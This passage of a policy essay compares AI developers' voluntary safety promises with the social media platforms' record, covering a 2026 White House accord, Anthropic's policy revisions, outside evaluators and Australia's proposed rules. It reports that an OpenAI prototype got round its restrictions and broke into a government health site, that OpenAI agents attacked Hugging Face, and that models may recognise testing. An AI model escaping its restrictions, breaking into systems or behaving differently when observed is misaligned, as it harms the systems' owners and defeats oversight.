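According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also wrote that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

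Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Days later, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. The SEC has legal powers over brokers, but the accord gives Clayton none over AI companies. He can call meetings, as the White House did in December, and embarrass a company that misses a deadline. The government is also a large customer for AI, which could give his requests more weight than the accord does.

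The accord covers Meta and xAI, which SAFA's plans leave out. Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his position, because each company hires its own auditor and no common body decides what counts as safe. This arrangement may be why the accord attracted six signatures while the executive order stalled, but it also means that each company's auditor could apply a different standard.

On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, though their joint call puts no duty on any company. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that he wanted national and international standards.

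The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is the end of 2026, the earliest anyone expects SAFA to open, and California's scheme may not start until 2028. The companies will so choose their first auditors before SAFA or California can say who is qualified. OpenAI's four assessors don't obviously fill this role, because an auditor of internal controls would have to check whether the company does what it has promised.

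## What the platform record predicts for AI, and where the comparison fails

AI companies made most of their recent promises, including the White House accord and access for outside assessors, under political pressure and without a court to enforce them. Social media companies made their promises in much the same way, and kept some far longer than others.

### When a company keeps a costly promise

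A company that cares only about money keeps a costly promise when d × L + p × F is greater than c. In this formula:

- d is how much the company's compliance lowers the chance of a law.
- L is what that law would cost the company.
- p × F is the expected penalty for breaking the promise, or the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.
- c is the cost of keeping the promise.

Suppose four companies have each promised to test their products thoroughly. Each company that keeps its promise lowers the chance of a law by 10 percentage points. The law would cost each company $200 million, and the tests cost each one $12 million. These numbers are invented.

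| Situation | d × L, $ million | p × F, $ million | c, $ million | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, no penalty | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Threat halves, no penalty | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 0 | 12 | No |
| Threat halves, with a penalty | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 9 | 12 | Yes |

After the threat halves, a company that stops testing saves $12 million and loses only $10 million from the higher chance of a law. But each of the other three also loses $10 million, so the group loses $40 million. If all four stop, the chance of a law rises by 20 points and each company loses $40 million to save $12 million. An expected penalty of $9 million, such as a 30% chance of a $30 million fine, would be enough to make them resume testing. Without the threat of a law, it wouldn't be enough, because the penalty is less than the $12 million a company saves by stopping.

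The formula leaves out reputation, staff and conscience. It would count the delay to Anthropic's next model, which Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, as a pure cost, but the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One rise in a share price is weak evidence, but investors may value a reputation for care. The formula also assumes that companies want to avoid a law, which is doubtful for some AI developers.

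Together with the platform record, the formula suggests four predictions for AI:

- Companies will share more about outside attackers than about their own failures, because a confession can bring a law closer. GIFCT's members exchange hashes of terrorists' videos, but Facebook told the Oversight Board about cross-check only when asked.
- They will obey rulings on single cases more readily than advice on strategy, because a single case costs little. Meta restores posts when the Board orders it to, but it didn't reverse its overhaul of January 2025.
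- They will trim promises before outsiders can audit them, because a company can't fail an audit on a promise it has dropped. The platforms cut 31% of their measures under the disinformation code before the audits began.
- They will retreat when the political threat fades, as Meta did on American fact-checking in the month that Donald Trump returned to office.

The platform record can't confirm these predictions, because it is where they come from. Only the AI evidence can test them.

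### Attackers and accidents

The Frontier Model Forum's members reportedly share information about Chinese companies that copy their models. Nobody has published an example of a member using the Forum to warn the others about one of its own failures.

In June 2026 an OpenAI prototype model got round its restrictions during training and broke into a section of an Australian government health statistics site that held private files. OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the information wasn't sensitive personal data. Neither article gives the date when OpenAI discovered the breach, so some of the delay may come from poor monitoring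 rather than reluctance to disclose it.

In public, AI companies have been more open than this. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its past tests and disclosed three breaches of its own. In 2024 it had published a list of ways it fell short of its safety policy, which Anthropic (2026) still displays. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In November 2026 the company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei added that the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Companies can more easily admit to faults that they have already fixed and that their rivals probably share.

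Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain embarrassing and alarming details. Facebook published nothing like them about cross-check. So the prediction seems right about private warnings between companies, as far as outsiders can tell, but too pessimistic about what AI developers will tell the public.

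### Single cases and broad advice

No outside body can order an AI developer to correct a particular decision, so nobody can yet compare how developers respond to binding rulings and to advice. The closest evidence is that they seem more willing to answer narrow questions than broad ones. For example, METR proposed a broad survey of OpenAI but was given one training run to review.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details and they can publicly challenge the redactions. Only METR has the third, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, at the first level, is reviewing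 one chapter of a risk report. This fits the prediction, but a cautious company would probably start a new evaluator on something small anyway.

The risk reports may provide a better test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to recommend ways to reduce the risks it has identified. Their reviews will be public, so readers will eventually be able to see whether Anthropic accepts advice to delay a model as readily as advice to fix a test.

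### Promises before the auditors arrive

Anthropic has changed its safety policy several times shortly before a promise would have become difficult to keep. Its ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first put them into effect in May 2025, after narrowing the security requirements on 14 May. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats Anthropic promised to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer promised to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

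Anthropic explained that these dangers came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which a jailbreak could allow more easily than theft. That may well be right, but the company reached this conclusion in the month when the stricter wording would have begun to matter. LinkedIn similarly concluded that "critical thinking" was too vague just before the auditors came.

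OpenAI is a clearer example. Its November agreements with assessors gave them much less access than Sam Altman had promised in September. thezvi notes that OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

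Anthropic then gave way on much of this, which counts against the prediction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

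Mowshowitz still doubts that the companies are giving evaluators everything they promised. He also criticises Anthropic for keeping its safety policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to satisfy California's frontier AI law. Anthropic separates them because it wants the policy to focus on catastrophic risks instead of covering every legal duty. The separation also leaves the company's most ambitious promises outside the framework.

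### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of dangerous ability, but left the highest levels largely undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did.

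On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". On the second point it cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged the strongest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also gave Business Insider a simpler explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

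The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
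| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table omits the case that is probably most likely, in which several developers compete closely and at least one is careless. Anthropic says that if a careful developer paused in that situation, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. TikTok took a similar position when it said it would keep its promises to fact-checkers only if comparable services kept theirs.

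Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone involved with the policy, defends the change on the ground that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company has basically given up hard commitments, though he thinks it better to do so openly than to break them quietly. Both can be right, because commitments that Anthropic could revise were never firm, but many people had understood them as firm.

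The change matches the prediction that companies retreat when the political threat fades, but the formula may give the wrong reason for it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have feared a law. It had hoped that its policy would shape legislation, and it counts California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code among its successes. The political climate could instead have made the promise more expensive to keep. Suppose that thorough testing costs a company $12 million if its rivals also test, but $30 million if they don't and take some of its customers. If a strong threat of a law makes testing worth $20 million to the company, testing is worthwhile only when its rivals test too. A law that bound everyone would remove the extra $18 million cost. Anthropic's account fits this explanation better, although a company that wanted to escape a costly promise could give the same account.

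Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements with published goals that it doesn't have to meet, and it grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of these goals almost three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it compared the system's findings with those of the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks, which is a more demanding check than Meta applied to many of the recommendations it marked "complete".

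### What happened when the pressure returned

If companies drop promises when a threat weakens, they should make more when it grows. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 increased the pressure. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said many people in the media had dismissed warnings about AI as speculation until a real company was hacked. She also doubted that voters ranked AI among their five most important issues, and her fellow guest Nathan Lambert wondered whether the public cared much at all. Still, the accord, the outside assessors and the plan for SAFA all came within five months of the attack.

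Anthropic also paused, though no promise required it to. An April revision of its policy had made clear that it could. In November it stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of early training for its next one from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delays as costly and said no incident had prompted them. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

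The timing fits a company responding to pressure, but it also fits one whose leaders became more worried. The company chose a delay of about six weeks, which is much less demanding than the old promise, under which a pause could have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

### Australia's plan for mandatory rules

Australia has responded to the pressure with a specific proposal. In July 2026 the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* announced national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* led with energy rules for data centres and payment for Australian artists, and expected legislation in early 2027. After the government learned about the break-in at its health statistics site, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 10 November that the standards would include compulsory safety rules for frontier AI.

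Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
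- adapt to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator, helped by the Australian AI Safety Institute, would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not yet decided how large the penalties will be, which companies the rules will cover, what counts as an incident or how quickly a company must report one.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI incident. According to Mayger, one is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Another is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and the Frontier Model Forum has argued for something similar.

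Australia's plan is good evidence that the threat of a law is real again, at least outside Washington. It also suggests that voluntary promises do little to remove that threat after a serious incident. Albanese made his announcement when the accord and the September promises were already public, and GIFCT's reforms after Christchurch didn't stop the EU from legislating on terrorist content.

A law in one medium-sized market can affect what developers do elsewhere. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, so leaving Australia would be awkward for it. Once a developer has set up rapid incident reporting for Australia, reporting in other countries takes less work. This lowers c in the formula, which makes a voluntary promise easier to keep.

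### The company's own product

Social media companies mostly police what their users do, but no outside user was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This strengthens the case for law, and so the threat of legislation that pushes companies to make voluntary promises. The First Amendment restricts laws about speech, but a rule requiring companies to contain their agents during a test is mainly about conduct. Companies are also easier to sue over their own products than over their users' posts, and California has sued OpenAI over its products.

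But the same difference makes candid warnings less likely, because an AI developer that warns others about a loss of control exposes its own failure. Misuse by customers is closer to the problem platforms face. A developer can ban a customer who is trying to make a virus and warn its competitors without admitting much about its own mistakes.

Outsiders also find it harder to check what happens before a model's release. Researchers can buy fake followers to see whether a platform removes them, but they can't test a model that only a developer's staff can use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was finished, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, and that models may recognise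 when they are being tested.

Apollo sells assessments, so it has an interest in wider access, but the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for its argument. Without people inside a company, the chance of catching it neglecting an unreleased model is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty. On this point, voluntary rules are likely to work worse for AI than they did for platforms.

### A danger without a hash

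AI developers have no equivalent of GIFCT's hashes for recognising a dangerous ability. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would give better evidence, but their results have remained ambiguous, and they take so long that newer models are available by the time they finish.

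Even the wording of a threshold can be disputed. Anthropic's February policy set one at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress. If a model made researchers twice as productive, but progress sped up by only 30% because they still had to wait for computers to run their experiments, the model would cross the threshold on the first reading but not on the second.

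GIFCT has faced a milder version of this problem, because its members have to judge whether a video glorifies an attack, but they can examine the video itself. AI developers can share jailbreaks and attackers' methods in much the same way, and the Frontier Model Forum's members say they do. When the question is what a model can do, developers can share test results and arguments. These are easier to dispute, so a company that wants to avoid a costly safeguard can more easily conclude that it doesn't need one.

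A wrong decision about a model may also be permanent. Facebook could restore "The Terror of War" after deleting the photograph, but a developer can't recall a model that thieves have copied, and nobody can reverse deaths in an epidemic. The Oversight Board's method of reviewing decisions afterwards is therefore a poor fit for the worst AI risks. Penalties are limited too, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, however much damage it does. These limits favour checks before release, and for some models before training, over rulings and fines afterwards.

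### A small number of companies

Only a few companies can train frontier models, which should make cooperation easier. In the example with four companies and a strong threat, the group could lower the chance of a law by 40 percentage points. If 20 companies shared that effect equally, each would lower the chance by only two points. That is worth $4 million (2% of $200 million), so none would spend $12 million on tests. Cheating is also easier to see in a small group, at least on promises about released products.

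The Buffalo video, which spread on a site outside GIFCT, shows the limits of a small group. SAFA's founders may have a similar problem with Meta and the developers of open models. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If Amodei is right, three companies that held back would be caught within months, and SAFA would have to persuade a growing number of developers.

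A small group can also restrict competition more easily, which is the basis of Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel. Having few companies therefore makes a voluntary scheme easier to start, but gives outsiders a good reason to want government supervision.

### When the industry asks for regulation

Amodei has gone further than most executives in asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of development. According to Mathur, the proposal would let regulators block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

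Facebook also asked for regulation. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *The Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules, including on harmful content and elections. Less than six years later he loosened Meta's own rules. A general request for rules carries little risk for a large company, because legislators may never act and the company can expect to influence the text if they do.

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, suspects something similar in AI. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, she argued that Amodei's September proposals could be an attempt to head off government regulation while pressure was rising. She also asked whether an industry-controlled body should make decisions that affect everyone.

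Amodei's November essay partly answers her. He wants states to be able to pass stricter rules than the federal government, and he doesn't want compliance with a safety law to protect a company from lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers that protection, and a company that only wanted protection from lawsuits would have asked for it again. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. A demanding law might still benefit Anthropic, since smaller competitors would find it harder to afford.

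Staff could be a more dependable source of pressure than executives. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Mowshowitz wonders whether some candidates mention safety to fit in. Employees can also lose, as when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. The AI companies' public requests for regulation are probably a real difference from the platforms, but Facebook's example is a good reason to give such requests weight only when they would put the company at some disadvantage.

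### Aircraft, cars and drugs

Amodei thinks other industries offer a better guide than social media. In June 2026 he wrote that the best analogy for AI regulation was cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. He proposed technical testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that approves American aircraft.

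This is a strong argument about what governments should do, because AI can cause physical and permanent harm. It has less bearing on how companies behave while they wait for a law. The platforms are a useful precedent for that, partly because Google, Microsoft and Meta joined voluntary schemes in both industries. Aircraft regulators also have well-understood tests of whether a wing will break, whereas an AI regulator would for now have to rely on tests that leave even a model's developer uncertain. It would spend much of its time judging the company's own arguments, as auditors do under the Digital Services Act.

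Published work linking the two fields has come from counter-terrorism specialists. GIFCT (2025) examined 13 frameworks for governing AI and discussed how terrorists use generative AI with 40 researchers, technology companies and UN staff. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, an article for GIFCT's academic network, points out that AI risk frameworks focus heavily on catastrophic dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. Both are about terrorists' use of AI, and both support the idea that platforms' knowledge of attackers can help AI developers. The platform record also gives more reason to expect this kind of cooperation than any other.
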